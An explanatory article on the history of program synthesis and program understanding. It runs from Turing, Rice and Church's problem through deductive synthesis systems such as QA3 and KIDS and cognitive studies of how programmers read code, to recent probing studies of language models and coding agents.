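# Program understanding in AI systems and the history of program synthesis

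## What do program synthesis and program understanding mean?

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a statement of what it should do. Program understanding is the ability to work out what an existing program does, what it is for, and what would happen if someone changed it. Researchers have pursued both since the 1950s, and both now matter for AI systems that write and repair software. Alan Turing had already argued in 1945 that programming need never become a drudge, because people could hand any mechanical part of it to the machine (quoted in Solar-Lezama, 2018, *Introduction to Program Synthesis*).

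A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly as they stand. It takes some data, its input, and produces a result, its output. Here is a complete one in Python, a widely used programming language:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a >= b:
        return a
    else:
        return b
```

The top line names the program and its two inputs, a and b. The next line compares them. If a is at least as big as b, the output is a; otherwise the output is b. Programmers call a short named program like this a function, and large software consists of thousands of functions that run one another.

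The semantics of a program is what it does when it runs, as distinct from its text. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) use a standard formal definition, in which the meaning of a program is the collection of all its traces. A trace is the sequence of states that the program passes through on one input. For the inputs 3 and 5, the trace of `larger` begins with a equal to 3 and b equal to 5. The test "3 is at least 5" fails, so the computer skips to the last line and outputs 5.

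The size of a change to a program's text doesn't determine whether its semantics change. Renaming a and b to x and y throughout is a meaning-preserving change, because the text changes but the behaviour stays the same. Replacing `>=` with `<=` changes only one character, but it makes the function return the smaller number.

### One specification, written three ways

A specification is a statement of what a program must do. Call the output of `larger` m. Then m must be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. In logical notation, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

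m ≥ a ∧ m ≥ b ∧ (m = a ∨ m = b)

This formula is a standard example in the field. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, uses it to show how several synthesis methods work. SyGuS's *Specification Language*, which documents a common format for synthesis problems, uses the same function as its example.

All of the formula's conditions are necessary. Without the requirement that m equal one of the inputs, a function that returned the larger number plus seven would pass. Alur and colleagues also give a weaker specification, which requires only that swapping the inputs leave the output unchanged and that the output be at least the first input. Both the larger number and the larger number plus seven satisfy it. The full formula allows only one output for each pair of numbers. If a exceeds b, m must be at least a, so it cannot equal b and must equal a. The formula doesn't specify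 which instructions produce the output, how fast they run, or what should happen when an input isn't a number.

The same specification can take the form of examples:

| a | b | output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

A person who knows no logic can write these down, but they are far more ambiguous. A function that returns whichever number is further from zero agrees with all three rows, yet for −8 and 2 it returns −8. The function "if a is 3, return 5; otherwise return a" also agrees with all three rows, but it fails on 1 and 9. More rows would rule out these two functions, but no finite table can rule out every wrong program, since a program can always store the table and do something else for all other inputs. Software teams face this problem daily because their test suites are collections of inputs with checks on the results. A test suite is the most common kind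 of oracle, which is anything that can determine whether an output is right.

In English, the specification is "return the larger of the two numbers". Most people will understand it correctly, but it leaves unclear whether "larger" refers to magnitude, which would make −8 larger than 2, and what counts as a number. Uncertainty about what counts as a number causes real bugs. Spreadsheets often store numbers as text, and Python compares text character by character, so `larger` returns "9" when given the text values "10" and "9". The writer probably didn't want that and never thought to exclude it.

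### Synthesis and autonomous programming

Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, in *Program Synthesis*, a survey of the field, define synthesis as automatically finding a program that satisfies the user's intent, where a specification of some form expresses that intent. They name two inherent difficulties: the intent is ambiguous, and the number of possible programs is typically enormous. Lecture slides from the University of Washington put the task in one line:

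∃P. ∀x. φ(x, P(x))

In words, the task is to find a program P such that, for every input x, the specification φ holds of x and the output P(x). This is hard because φ must hold for every input. On the slides, φ may be a formula, a reference program, a set of examples or a demonstration. Synthesis is useful when φ is easier to write or check than P. `larger` is a poor candidate because its formula is about as long as its code. A route planner is a better candidate because its specification, "the shortest route on this map", is shorter than the program that finds the route.

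Compilers also produce programs automatically, by applying fixed rules in a fixed order to translate human-readable code into machine instructions. Solar-Lezama distinguishes synthesis from compilation by its use of search, since a synthesizer has to discover how to perform the task, usually by looking through candidate programs. He concedes that the line is blurry because some compilers search too.

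His definition also lets the user restrict the program's form as well as its behaviour, and this restriction can determine whether a solution exists. Alur and colleagues consider candidates that only add up inputs and constants, so each has the form pa + qb + c for some fixed whole numbers p, q and c. No such candidate meets even their weaker specification, because the output of `larger` switches from following one input to following the other, which a plain sum can't do. A solution does exist if candidates can also use "if … then … else". Many practical systems build the restriction into a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of task, which keeps the number of possible programs low.

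Autonomous programming is the more ambitious goal of taking software from a stated need to a working, maintained program without a programmer guiding or repairing the work. Solar-Lezama divides the challenges of synthesis into intention (how users convey what they want), invention (finding code that does it) and adaptation (fixing, speeding up and maintaining existing software). A synthesizer that receives a finished specification for a new function faces only invention. But if a shopkeeper asks for "a page where customers can book repairs", somebody has to ask what happens when two customers pick the same slot, and change the code two years later when the payment company alters its service. An old objection to autonomous programming is that a specification complete enough to build from is effectively already a program.

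### A ladder of understanding

Program understanding matters because little programming starts from scratch. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) cites studies which found that developers spend most of their time understanding existing code. Understanding comes in degrees, as `larger` shows.

The lowest level of program understanding is predicting the output for a single input. Given the text of the function and the numbers 3 and 5, a reader states the output, 5, without running the code. The reader can get this answer by tracing the code by hand or by guessing from the function's name.

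At the next level, the reader can work out what the program does on any input, including negative, equal or enormous numbers. This also includes inputs that make the program stop with an error, as `larger` does when one input is the number 3 and the other is the text "5". Memorising that 3 and 5 give 5 is not enough for this. Spiess and colleagues argue that a system that truly understands a program should be right on all its inputs, so they also test each program on a set of altered inputs and give credit only if every prediction is correct. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, predicted 99% of the outputs on the original inputs but earned this credit on only 56% of the programs.

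Judging program equivalence, whether two programs give the same output on every possible input, is harder again. Compare `larger` with a function that returns

(a + b + |a − b|) / 2

where |a − b| is the gap between the two numbers. The texts have almost nothing in common. But the sum plus the gap is twice the larger number, so half of it is the larger number, and on paper the functions are equivalent. On a machine that stores whole numbers in the common 32-bit format they aren't. The largest number that fits is a little over 2.1 billion, so if both inputs are two billion the addition overflows and the answer comes out wrong. `larger` never adds anything, and gets it right. A single overlooked case like this is enough to sink a claim of equivalence.

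Recovering the purpose of code is a different task from tracing what it does. Suppose a shop's software contains the line `larger(price - discount, 0)`. Anyone who can trace code can say what the line returns, but no trace contains the reason for it, which is that a price must never fall below zero. Researchers have automated a formal part of recovering purpose by running synthesis in reverse. Solar-Lezama describes work, beginning with Jha, Gulwani, Seshia and Tiwari, that starts from code and infers a specification of its behaviour. Such a method could recover that the line returns the larger of two numbers, but it would not recover the shop's reason for including it.

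The highest level of understanding is foreseeing the effect of a change. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) include this in their working definition of code understanding, which is acquiring knowledge of how a program is built and reasoning about its behaviour in order to guide later edits. Changing `>=` to `>` in `larger` has no effect, because the two versions differ only when a and b are the same number. Changing it to `<=` makes every ordinary sale in the shop free. Adding a compulsory third input causes every line elsewhere that supplies two inputs to fail. These consequences for the shop aren't visible in the function's five lines, because they depend on code in other files, which the person making the edit may never have opened.

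A reader can reach these levels of understanding in any order. Someone who can't trace a line of code can still tell what a function is for if it is named `larger`, and it is possible to trace the pricing code correctly without learning why it exists. In people, the skills do seem to be related. Jin and Rinard cite research on novice programmers that links accurate tracing to the ability to explain code. The same may not hold for a machine that learned from billions of lines of code in which functions have descriptive names.

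### What no procedure can decide

Some of these questions have no general solution, for people or machines. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program, H, could. Then a programmer could use H to build another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to predict whether that program finishes when its input is its own text. If the prediction is "finishes", D runs forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and can't exist as supposed.

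Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that, as with halting, no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given property of behaviour. This holds for every property that concerns what programs do, rather than how their text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. One such property, from the running example, is "returns the larger of its two inputs". For any program Q that may or may not finish, we can write a new function that runs Q, discards the result, and then returns the larger of a and b. This function returns the larger input if Q finishes and never returns anything if Q doesn't. A procedure that could always recognise functions that return the larger input would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction rules out a general test for equivalence, since the new function is equivalent to `larger`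 only if Q finishes.

The theorems leave open the possibility of understanding most of the programs that people write, even though they rule out a procedure that is right about every program. Rice remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". For example, we can show that `larger` is correct for infinitely many inputs, without running it, by considering two cases. If a is at least b, the output is a, which is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. Otherwise b exceeds a, the output is b, and the same conditions hold.

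Automated tools can do comparable work on real software. In *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko describe a tool for proving that programs finish. It can handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, and they tested it on device drivers, the programs that connect a computer to its hardware. The tool doesn't contradict Turing's result, because it may fail to give an answer for some programs.

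A program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. A short program can take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. The Collatz conjecture, which resisted proof for decades, is that the program reaches 1 from every starting number. Ordinary software, such as payroll software, rarely depends on questions like this. Human programmers can't decide for every program whether it halts either, yet we still say they understand code. Undecidability also doesn't excuse a system that fails on an ordinary loop.

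### Reliable behaviour and internal models

People who ask whether an AI system "understands" a program may be asking whether it reliably gives right answers, or whether it contains something that works as a model of the program. A system can give right answers without such a model. For example, a table of correct answers for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 would get 10,000 questions about `larger` right without comparing any numbers, but it would have no answer for 100 and 3.

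In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of a target when it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target, and produces reliable predictions. This kind of understanding comes in degrees, with pure memorisation at the bottom. Freeborn argues that in neural networks it is often fragmented, without a small set of general principles to unify it. He leaves large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, for separate treatment.

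Evidence about behaviour is comparatively easy to gather. Researchers ask a model questions with new inputs or renamed variables and count the right answers, which works even on a commercial model whose internals are secret. This evidence has the same weakness as the table of three examples, because a finite set of right answers always fits more than one explanation.

Evidence about internal models requires access to the network. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to recover a particular fact from them. Jin and Rinard trained a language model from scratch on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The training text contained the grids before and after each program ran, but not the states in between. Their best probe still recovered the robot's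 intermediate position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle with an average accuracy of about 82%. Because the probe might have learned to interpret the instructions by itself, Jin and Rinard also trained new probes on the same hidden states with the meanings of the instructions altered. These did worse, which suggests that the original meanings were in the model. The experiment was careful, but the robot programs were very simple. They had no "if" and no loops, so `larger` could not be written in that language.

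In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) applied the method to real software. They studied coding agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run tests. Probes could detect from the hidden states whether the code at that moment passed its tests. They scored up to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is well above chance but well short of dependable.

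Even if a probe recovers an answer perfectly from a model's hidden states, the model's own remaining computation may not be able to decode it, as *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out. A model could carry the robot's correct position in its hidden states and still print the wrong one.

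## Can a program be derived from a logical specification?

The formula for `larger` specifies the output for every pair of numbers but not how to compute it. From the late 1950s, logicians and computer scientists tried to derive programs from formulas by logic alone, so that each program would come with a proof of its correctness. They succeeded for small programs. For bigger ones, the search for a proof took too long unless a person guided it, and writing the formula itself took substantial work.

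### Church's problem

In 1957, the American logician Alonzo Church posed an early version of the task for what are now called reactive programs, which run indefinitely and respond as inputs arrive. A lift controller, for example, must act on each button press without knowing which button comes next. According to a tutorial by Wolfgang Thomas, Church asked for a procedure with finitely many internal states that turns any input sequence into an output sequence, letter by letter, so that the two sequences together satisfy a given specification.

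Researchers came to treat this as a game. In each round, the environment picks an input and the program responds with an output. The game never ends, and the program wins if the entire sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969 for any specification in a particular logic of time steps. Thomas explains that their method decides whether the program can always win and, if so, constructs a winning strategy that needs only finite memory. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns programs whose memory can grow without limit.

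Some specifications are consistent but impossible to meet. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, gives the example of a system that must issue a grant now exactly when a request will come later. Every sequence of requests has a correct sequence of grants, but a program would have to know future requests to produce it.

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner worked out in 1989 how long synthesis takes for specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In the worst case, the number of steps is doubly exponential, growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the specification. Taken literally, that is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6.

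Pnueli traces each exponential to a stage of the method. The first stage translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the record of play and accepts or rejects it. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and it may guess what will happen later, which a real program can't do. The second stage removes the guessing by building a new automaton that tracks every state the old one might be in, and k states form 2ᵏ different sets.

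*A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) says that the result did not encourage further work. Interest revived when researchers found fragments of temporal logic for which synthesis is efficient. They have since used it to produce communication protocols for hardware circuits and controllers for systems that combine software with physical machinery. The doubly exponential bound still holds for the full logic, which these applications don't need.

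### Reading a program off a proof

Most programs take an input, return a result and stop. In 1969 Cordell Green, and separately Waldinger and Lee (1969), in *PROW*, wrote programs of this kind using automated theorem provers, which are software that searches for a proof of a given statement. They stated the specification as a claim that a suitable output exists: for every a and b, there is an m that satisfies the formula. A proof of this claim can serve as a program if it is constructive. Manna and Waldinger (1992), in *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*, explain that a constructive proof must indicate how to find the output as well as establish that one exists. A proof that derives a contradiction from the absence of any m may be valid but may not provide a way to find m.

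Green's system, QA3, kept a note beside the statement it was proving, recording what the prover had substituted for the unknown output. When the proof was complete, the note contained the answer. Manna and Waldinger turned this note into a column of a table in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1978), and published a journal article under the same title in 1980. Here is their method applied to `larger`. Each row means that if the condition holds, the output beside it meets the specification.

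| Row | Condition still to prove | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m ≥ a ∧ m ≥ b ∧ (m = a ∨ m = b) | m |
| 2 | a ≥ b | a |
| 3 | b ≥ a | b |
| 4 | not (a ≥ b) | b |
| 5 | nothing | if a ≥ b then a else b |

Row 1 is the specification, with the output still unknown. Its last part allows m to be either a or b, so the prover tries both. Replacing m with a gives a ≥ a, a ≥ b, and "a = a or a = b". The first and last are true for any numbers, so the prover deletes them, leaving row 2. Replacing m with b likewise gives row 3.

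The prover also starts with some general facts about numbers, including that for any two numbers, at least one is greater than or equal to the other. So if a ≥ b is false, b ≥ a must be true, which lets the prover derive row 4 from row 3.

Rows 2 and 4 now have opposite conditions, so one of them holds for any two numbers. Resolution, a rule of inference from the logician J. A. Robinson, lets the prover combine the two rows and cancel the conditions, which leaves nothing to prove. The rows had different outputs, so the prover keeps both, along with the test that chooses between them. The two cases of the proof have become the two branches of an "if", and the output of row 5 is the program `larger`.

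The output column must contain only operations that a computer can carry out. If the prover's facts included a symbol for "the larger of", it could return that symbol as its answer, which would be provably correct but useless. *Program Synthesis in Saturation* (Hozzová, Kovács and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes the list of permitted symbols part of the specification. It builds a modern version of the method into the theorem prover Vampire. Whenever Vampire finds an output that works under some condition, it stores the output with its condition and goes on to prove the case in which the condition is false. When no cases remain, it assembles the stored pairs into a chain of "if … then … else". *The Vampire Diary* (2025) still includes synthesis among the prover's modes. The 2024 method covers only programs without recursion, which excludes most programs of any interest.

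### Why recursion requires induction

`larger` makes only one comparison, but sorting takes more steps as the list gets longer, so a sorting program needs a loop or recursion, in which a function calls itself on a smaller input. A proof with a fixed number of cases can't produce such a program, but a proof by mathematical induction can, because induction proves a statement for each input by assuming it holds for all smaller ones.

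Manna and Waldinger derive a program, div, from a logical specification. The program finds how many times a positive number j fits into a non-negative number i. The specification requires a y such that i = y·j + z, where the remainder z is at least 0 and less than j.

The derivation first sets y = 0. The equation becomes i = z, so the remainder is i, which is acceptable only if i < j. This gives a row with the condition i < j and the output 0.

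Any other y is one more than some number y₁. The equation becomes i = y₁·j + j + z, and taking j from both sides gives i − j = y₁·j + z. That is the original problem again, with i − j in place of i. By induction, the prover may assume that the program under construction already works on smaller inputs. So div(i − j, j) supplies y₁, and the output is div(i − j, j) + 1. The assumption is legitimate only if i − j is smaller than i and not negative, which is the case when j is positive and no larger than i. Merging the two cases as before gives the program:

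```
div(i, j) = if i < j then 0
            else div(i - j, j) + 1
```

For 17 and 5 it subtracts 5 three times, reaches 2 and returns 3. The induction hypothesis has become the recursive call.

The difficulty is finding the right induction hypothesis. Induction is a pattern with a separate instance for each of the infinitely many properties someone might want to prove, so a programmer can't give it to the prover at the start as a single fact. Manna and Waldinger report that the 1969 systems had trouble forming programs with loops because induction was hard to represent within resolution. Later provers could do induction, but their designers had given up the ability to prove that something exists, which made them useless for synthesis.

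Their own remedy was to introduce a hypothesis only when a new row exactly repeats the form of an earlier one, as i − j = y₁·j + z does above. Adding hypotheses more freely would fill the table with irrelevant statements and obstruct the proof. They also had to wait until late in the derivation to define "smaller", because div has two inputs and the proof works only if one measures size by the first.

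Often no row repeats exactly. An obvious way to reverse a list is to reverse everything after the first element and then attach that element at the end, but this is slow because each attachment runs through the list again. A faster program moves elements one at a time onto a second, initially empty list. To derive it, the prover would need the idea a human programmer would have, which is to solve the more general problem of reversing one list and placing the result in front of another, although the specification mentions only one list. Manna and Waldinger print the faster program and say that its derivation needs generalisation, which they don't discuss.

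### What the systems produced

Waldinger and Lee claimed that the LISP programs PROW wrote were free of logical errors and needed no debugging. This was true as long as the specification and the facts given to the prover were correct. However, a research proposal from SRI, *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, describes the performance of the earlier work as "disappointing" and attributes this partly to weak theorem proving.

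A decade later the examples were still tiny. Besides div, Manna and Waldinger derive programs that find a remainder, return the last element of a list, or remove that element. Each consists of one "if" and one recursive call. The derivation of div takes 19 rows, even though it skips routine algebra and follows a path they had chosen themselves. Their paper leaves aside how a machine should choose the path, and the method had not been implemented. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes a system of theirs that did run, DEDALUS, which rewrote the specification step by step and needed special machinery for conditionals and recursive calls.

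The Kestrel Institute, a research organisation in California, got much further by letting a person make the hard choices. Its system KIDS was active from 1987 to 2001, according to the institute's *KIDS (Kestrel Interactive Development System) Project*. The user describes the subject area formally, writes a specification and picks a general strategy from a menu. One such strategy is divide-and-conquer, which splits a problem into smaller ones and combines their solutions. KIDS works out how the strategy applies, with some help from the user. The user then selects parts of the program and chooses optimisations for them, which KIDS carries out automatically, usually in a few seconds.

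Smith and Cordell Green report in *Toward Practical Applications of Software Synthesis* (1996) that people had used KIDS to derive more than 70 algorithms. The most impressive were programs that scheduled military transport. One of these produced a detailed schedule for about 10,000 movements of people and cargo in one to three minutes, while one program in military use took several hours and another took about 36 hours. These comparisons are rough, because Smith and Green had no direct access to the other programs and took their running times from a published review and a retired military planner. The schedulers also handled different constraints. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain away, and the Pacific Air Force used another KIDS scheduler as the only scheduler in an international exercise in September 1995.

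### Why the approach did not scale

A theorem prover makes new statements by combining old ones, and each new statement can combine with all the others. Suppose it starts with 20 statements and every pair yields one more. After one round it has 210, after two about 22,000, and after three about 245 million. Most pairs yield nothing, so actual growth is slower, but most of an unguided prover's work still goes into statements that never enter the proof. Manna and Waldinger give an example in which resolution can combine two short statements in four ways, only one of them useful. They add a rule that blocks the other three, though rules like this slow the growth without stopping it.

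Success also depended on how people wrote the problem as axioms. Green's QA3 solved the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. But several people wrote axioms for the puzzle, and many of their versions led to no solution. KIDS avoided much of the search for a solution because its users supplied the strategy and its designers had already encoded their knowledge of families of algorithms.

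The other obstacle was writing the specification. Manna and Waldinger specify sorting in one line, which says that the output must be in order and must be a rearrangement of the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Most people who ask for a sorted list would not think to state that condition, and "rearrangement" needs a formal definition before a prover can use it. For a payroll system, the specification would have to include the tax rules and every exception to them.

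The transport schedulers show how much work this takes in practice. Smith and Green report that to produce schedules aircraft could fly, the developers had to describe aircraft, crews and their duty days, ground staff and parking space. They went through many cycles of learning from the users, extending the description, generating new code and watching people work with it, a process Smith and Green call time-consuming but essential. Synthesis had made the code easy to regenerate, and the effort had shifted to finding out what the program should do.

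### Hüttel's argument about language models

In January 2025 the computer scientist Hans Hüttel used results of this kind to argue against the claim that AI will make programming obsolete. His column in Communications of the ACM, *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, answers Matt Welsh, who had predicted in the same magazine that AI would generate even the simple programs people still needed.

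Hüttel argues from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. In 1979 Richard Statman studied a minimal programming language in which each program has a type, a weak specification that describes the kinds of data the program takes and returns. He proved that deciding whether any program has a given type is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that such problems need exponential time. If they do, a specification of size n can require around 2ⁿ steps.

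Hüttel then extends the argument to English. Formal specification languages are, apart from their notation, parts of English, so synthesis from English can't be easier than synthesis from them, and the ambiguity of English makes it harder. He concedes that language models sometimes produce reasonable code and may be useful to programmers, but concludes that it is unreasonable to expect them to provide a general tool for program synthesis.

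This is true in the worst case. If the common belief about PSPACE is right, no system will quickly return a correct program for every specification that has one. But the theorems apply to any solver, so a human programmer given one of Statman's hard cases faces the same 2ⁿ steps. To show that programming will remain a human job, Hüttel would need to identify something that people can do and machines can't, which complexity theory doesn't provide.

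The hard cases are also rare in ordinary work. Many practical scheduling problems are NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that solves all of them. But Smith and Green found that on many real transport problems their scheduler reached a complete schedule without undoing a choice. Hüttel says that methods based on the Hindley–Milner type system, which works out the types in a program automatically, sometimes need unreasonable resources. That is true in the worst case, but compilers for languages such as OCaml and Haskell use versions of the system every day, because people don't write the programs that would require those resources.

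His argument also assumes that a system must produce a program that is certain to be correct whenever one exists. The theorems do not cover a system that proposes a program, checks it as well as it can and sometimes gives up, which is also how programmers work. A weaker claim than Welsh's, that machines could write most of the software that people now write, is therefore compatible with what Statman proved, and only the record of actual systems can support or refute it.

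These replies don't resolve the problem of ambiguity, which doesn't depend on how hard the search is. A theorem prover guarantees that a program meets its formula, but a request in English has no formula until somebody settles what the request means. Without that, a faster or cleverer synthesizer would only produce a program for the wrong reading sooner. English can also hide a requirement that no program could meet, such as "Show a warning only when a failure is coming" for a machine's control panel. Unless something measurable precedes every failure, this describes Pnueli's clairvoyant system again. A formal method would reject the requirement, while someone reading it in English might accept it. Hüttel thinks natural language is most useful when developers and users discuss what they need. He allows that language models might help with that conversation, though he wouldn't call it programming.

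## How did researchers try to make machines understand code?

Theorem provers derived programs from specifications. From the 1970s, other researchers worked in the opposite direction, trying to explain what an existing program does and why. Many started from how people read code, since experienced programmers understand it without proving theorems. Others looked for mathematical methods to establish facts about a program that hold for every input.

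One small program illustrates both approaches. It takes a list of the quantities that a firm's clients ordered this month, with 0 for a client who ordered nothing. It computes the average order over all clients and over those who actually ordered. The original is in COBOL, an old business language, and many studies of program comprehension used it, including Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*. In Python, without the printing, it looks like this:

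```
1   total = 0
2   clients = 0
3   inactive = 0
4   for order in orders:
5       clients = clients + 1
6       total = total + order
7       if order == 0:
8           inactive = inactive + 1
9   average = total / clients
10  active_average = total / (clients - inactive)
```

### How people read programs

According to Soloway and Ehrlich's *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), expert programmers have two kinds of knowledge that novices lack. The first is programming plans, which are stock fragments of code that achieve a common purpose. Lines 1 and 6, for example, form a running-total plan, which starts at zero and adds each item in turn. The second is rules of discourse, which are conventions for combining plans, such as giving a variable a name that reflects its purpose.

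Soloway and his colleagues tested this idea by removing a line from a program and asking people to fill it in, without telling them what the program was for. Experienced programmers tended to supply the line that fit the plan, while novices' answers varied widely. Programmers also found a program harder to understand when it departed from the usual plans.

These results show that experts know plans, but not that they mentally organise a program by plan. Pennington tested that claim against a rival theory, that readers divide a program by its order of execution into sequences, loops and branches. Line 1 belongs with line 6 if the lines are grouped by plan, but with lines 2 and 3 if they are grouped by order of execution.

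She recruited 80 professional programmers, half working in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, a language for scientific computing. Each studied eight 15-line programs for four and a half minutes apiece, then judged whether particular lines had appeared in them. If two lines are stored close together in memory, seeing one should speed up recognition of the other. The programmers recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster after a line from the same block than after a line from the same plan, a small gain given that responses took about 2.7 seconds. Their answers to questions were consistent with this result. They were wrong on 15% of questions about single operations, 21% about the order of execution, 28% about how data moved through the program and 34% about its purpose. Some of these differences may reflect harder questions rather than the way people store programs.

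For a second experiment, Pennington brought back 40 of the programmers, from the top and bottom quarters of the first. They studied a 200-line program that tracked the space for cables in a building, and again understood its purpose less well than its order of execution. After they spent up to half an hour modifying the program, the pattern reversed, and they made the fewest errors on data movement and purpose. Their descriptions of purpose were mostly about cables and buildings, while their descriptions of procedure were mostly about files and searches. The task had evidently led them to connect the code with the things it was about.

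After 45 minutes of study, the stronger group still missed about 40% of the questions, once Pennington had corrected for guessing. They answered from memory, which ordinary work rarely requires.

It is less clear how much of a program people need to read. For *Mental models and software maintenance* (1987), Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues videotaped experienced programmers adding a feature to a personnel database. Some traced the flow of data through the whole program before changing it, and their changes worked. Others read only what they thought they needed, and their changes failed because they missed interactions between distant parts. Balepur and colleagues still draw on this study to define code understanding for coding agents.

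The finding did not hold for a larger program. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, gave 12 programmers a 636-line text formatter and asked each to make one of four changes. Nobody read it systematically. On average they looked at a fifth of its procedures, and in total they traced the execution of a piece of code in detail only twice. They generally did well, though they too missed some distant interactions. Koenemann and Robertson attribute the difference to size, because reading everything becomes too much work as programs grow.

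Programmers can understand code by making informed guesses. One who had seen a procedure called `putfoot`, which prints page footers, correctly predicted a companion called `puthead`. This fits a theory by the psychologist Ruven Brooks, in which a reader forms a hypothesis about a program, often from its name alone, and searches the text for confirming details called beacons. A typical beacon for sorting is a pair of loops that compares two values and swaps them. *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) reports an experiment by Susan Wiedenbeck in which experts recalled 77% of beacon lines and 47% of other lines. Novices recalled only 13% of the beacon lines.

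### Giving a machine a library of plans

In Soloway's account, as Tiemens describes it, programmers turn goals into plans and plans into code, so a reader can recover the goals by applying the same rules backwards. A computer could understand code the same way if someone wrote down the plans.

Charles Rich and Richard Waters began working on program understanding at MIT in the 1970s, in the Programmer's Apprentice project. They wanted an assistant that shared a programmer's vocabulary of standard fragments, so that the two could discuss a program without spelling out every line. They represented a fragment as a plan, which has roles for data and operations, limits on what may fill each role, and links that show how data and control pass between them. For example, the plan for a running total has roles for a starting value, a source of items and an addition, with a link that carries each result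 into the next addition. A prototype editor, KBEmacs, let a programmer request a fragment by name and fill in its roles.

Recognising plans in someone else's code is harder, because the same plan can be written in many ways. Linda Wills, who worked in the same group, handled this by converting the program into a graph, in which nodes stand for operations and arrows show where each result goes. In the graph for `total`, an addition receives zero on the first pass of the loop, an order on every pass, and its own previous result on each later pass. The graph omits variable names and any ordering of lines that doesn't affect the result. Renaming `total` or swapping lines 5 and 6 therefore produces the same graph, so neither change affects recognition.

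Wills wrote the library as a grammar for graphs. Using one rule, the parser recognizes the pattern around `total` as a sum and replaces it with a single node, "sum of orders". Lines 2 and 5 become "count of orders" in the same way. A higher-level rule defines an average as a sum divided by a count of the same collection, so line 9 becomes "average of orders".

Line 10 doesn't fit that rule, because its sum covers all the clients but its divisor counts only those who ordered. The answer is still right, since clients who ordered nothing add nothing to the total. A person can work this out quickly, but the recogniser can't unless its library contains a rule for this trick or some way to reason about zeros. Real programs contain a great many sensible shortcuts like this one.

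PROUST, which Lewis Johnson and Soloway built at Yale in the 1980s, diagnosed mistakes in students' Pascal programs. This was an easier version of the problem because the developers supplied a list of goals for each assignment in advance, such as computing a sum. PROUST looked up plans for each goal and tried to match them to the student's code. If a plan almost fitted, PROUST looked for a known mistake that would explain the difference, such as failing to set a total to zero at the start. It could then describe the error in terms of what the student had been trying to do.

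PROUST's best-known test was the Rainfall Problem, in which students wrote programs to read daily rainfall figures until a stop value appeared and report statistics such as the average and the maximum. PROUST fully analysed roughly three-quarters of the solutions and found most of the bugs in those. On a longer banking assignment, it fully analysed a much smaller share. These programs were short, the goals were known, and hundreds of students were attempting the same thing, so the conditions were about as favourable to plan recognition as possible. PROUST failed mostly on code that matched none of its stored plans or mistakes.

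Wills's system had no list of goals, and she applied it to programs of up to about a thousand lines. Beyond that size, both the work of building the plan library and the computation needed to match it against the code increase. Pennington estimates that programmers know hundreds of plans, perhaps thousands, and Rich and Waters drew theirs from their own intuitions about programming. Each plan added to the library gives the parser more patterns to try at every point in the program, and matching parts of graphs is NP-hard in general.

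Plans also overlap. The loop in the example carries out parts of three plans, and both averages use `total`. A graph can separate plans that are only interleaved in the text, but if a programmer has merged two computations to save time, the grammar may no longer match either plan. Later researchers trained statistical models on large collections of code instead of writing the library by hand.

### Linking code to the outside world

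Even a perfect plan recogniser would report only that the example computes a sum, two counts and two averages, not that the numbers are orders or that the firm has clients. Tiemens observes that plans describe the lower levels of a program well, but not the link between an activity such as invoicing and the program's overall design.

Ted Biggerstaff, Bharat Mitbander and Dallas Webster named this difficulty the concept assignment problem in 1993. The task is to discover which human concepts a program deals with and which parts of the code implement each one. They distinguished programming concepts, such as searching and sorting, from concepts such as reserving a seat on a plane. A parser may be able to find the first kind because their structure appears in the code, but no structure in the code defines an airline seat.

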